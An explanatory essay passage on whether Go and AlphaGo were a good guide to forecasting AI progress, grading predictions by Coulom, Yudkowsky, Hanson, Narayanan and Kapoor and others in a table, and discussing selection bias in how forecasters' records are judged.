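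Hassabis had more reason than most to promote AlphaGo, but he was cautious too. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes him saying in December 2018 that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the transitions between states are so well specified. He expected the real world to be much harder to model.

### Room for improvement over people

In a 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against extrapolating from games. They wrote that relatively few real tasks leave machines as much room to outperform people as chess does, because human limitations usually matter less. A chess player can consider only a tiny fraction of the positions that a computer examines. In forecasting elections, much of the error comes from chance, and they think skilled people may already be close to the limit of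 accuracy.

Where chance limits how accurate any prediction can be, an AI system may have little room to improve on the best humans. If the best possible forecast from all available information picked the winner of a close election 75% of the time, and the best human forecasters managed 72%, an AI system could gain at most three percentage points, however much it computed. In most fields, though, nobody knows in advance where that limit lies. AlphaFold 2 cut the error in predicting protein shapes to about a third of the next best group's, so tasks outside games can also leave a lot of room for improvement.

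Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what AI can do from its effects on society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their view that a long chain of causes connects the two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. This difference did not matter for AlphaGo, because playing well was all it had to do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that tests can mislead and that adoption takes time, but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using these points to play down AI's impact. Slow adoption delays the effects of a new ability, but it is weak evidence about how soon the ability will arrive.

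### A small and selected sample

| Prediction | Deadline | Result by autumn 2026 | Was Go a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom, 2014: Go programs need ten more years | 2024 | Wrong by about eight years | No, earlier Go programs misled him |
| A reader, 2017: the method will work for chess | None | Right within two months | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: simple designs can replace many specialised parts | None | Largely right for language models | Yes |
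| Yudkowsky, 2017: AI can do without accumulated human knowledge | None | Wrong for language models, though they absorbed it quickly | No |
| Hanson, 2017: broad systems need a mass of complex detail | None | Mixed | He gave Go little weight |
| A reader, 2017: general AI will learn mostly from people | None | Right so far | Yes, as a contrast |
| Kurenkov, 2018: Dota 2 is far out of reach | None | Champions lost a restricted version about a year later | No, he overrated the differences |
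| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: few real tasks leave as much room above people as chess | None | Open | They used chess as a contrast |

Only Coulom gave a date, and he did so reluctantly. Without a date or a clear test, a forecaster can often defend a claim whatever happens, and the grader has a lot of freedom too. For example, the table splits Yudkowsky's argument in two, but a critic who graded it as a whole could call it either right or wrong.

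People also tend to remember predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong. If 50 people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one got all five right, and that person might look like an excellent forecaster. Selection can also be deliberate. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* explains that it focuses on the negative side of Yudkowsky's record because newcomers seemed unaware of it. That is a fair purpose, but examples chosen this way cannot show how often Yudkowsky is right.

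*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reduced this problem by grading a single long debate instead of picking statements from two careers, but the result was still close. Hanson won three of the five clear topics and Yudkowsky won two. Two of Hanson's wins, on sharing knowledge and sharing improvements, came from nearly the same prediction. The reviewer concludes only that Hanson did a little better and warns that the sample is small.

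After the original AlphaGo's success, Hanson asked people who expected a sudden jump to assemble a large dataset of software projects and measure how often one innovation had produced a big gain across many tasks. This method is sounder than listing famous predictions because it would also count the many projects that led to small gains or none.
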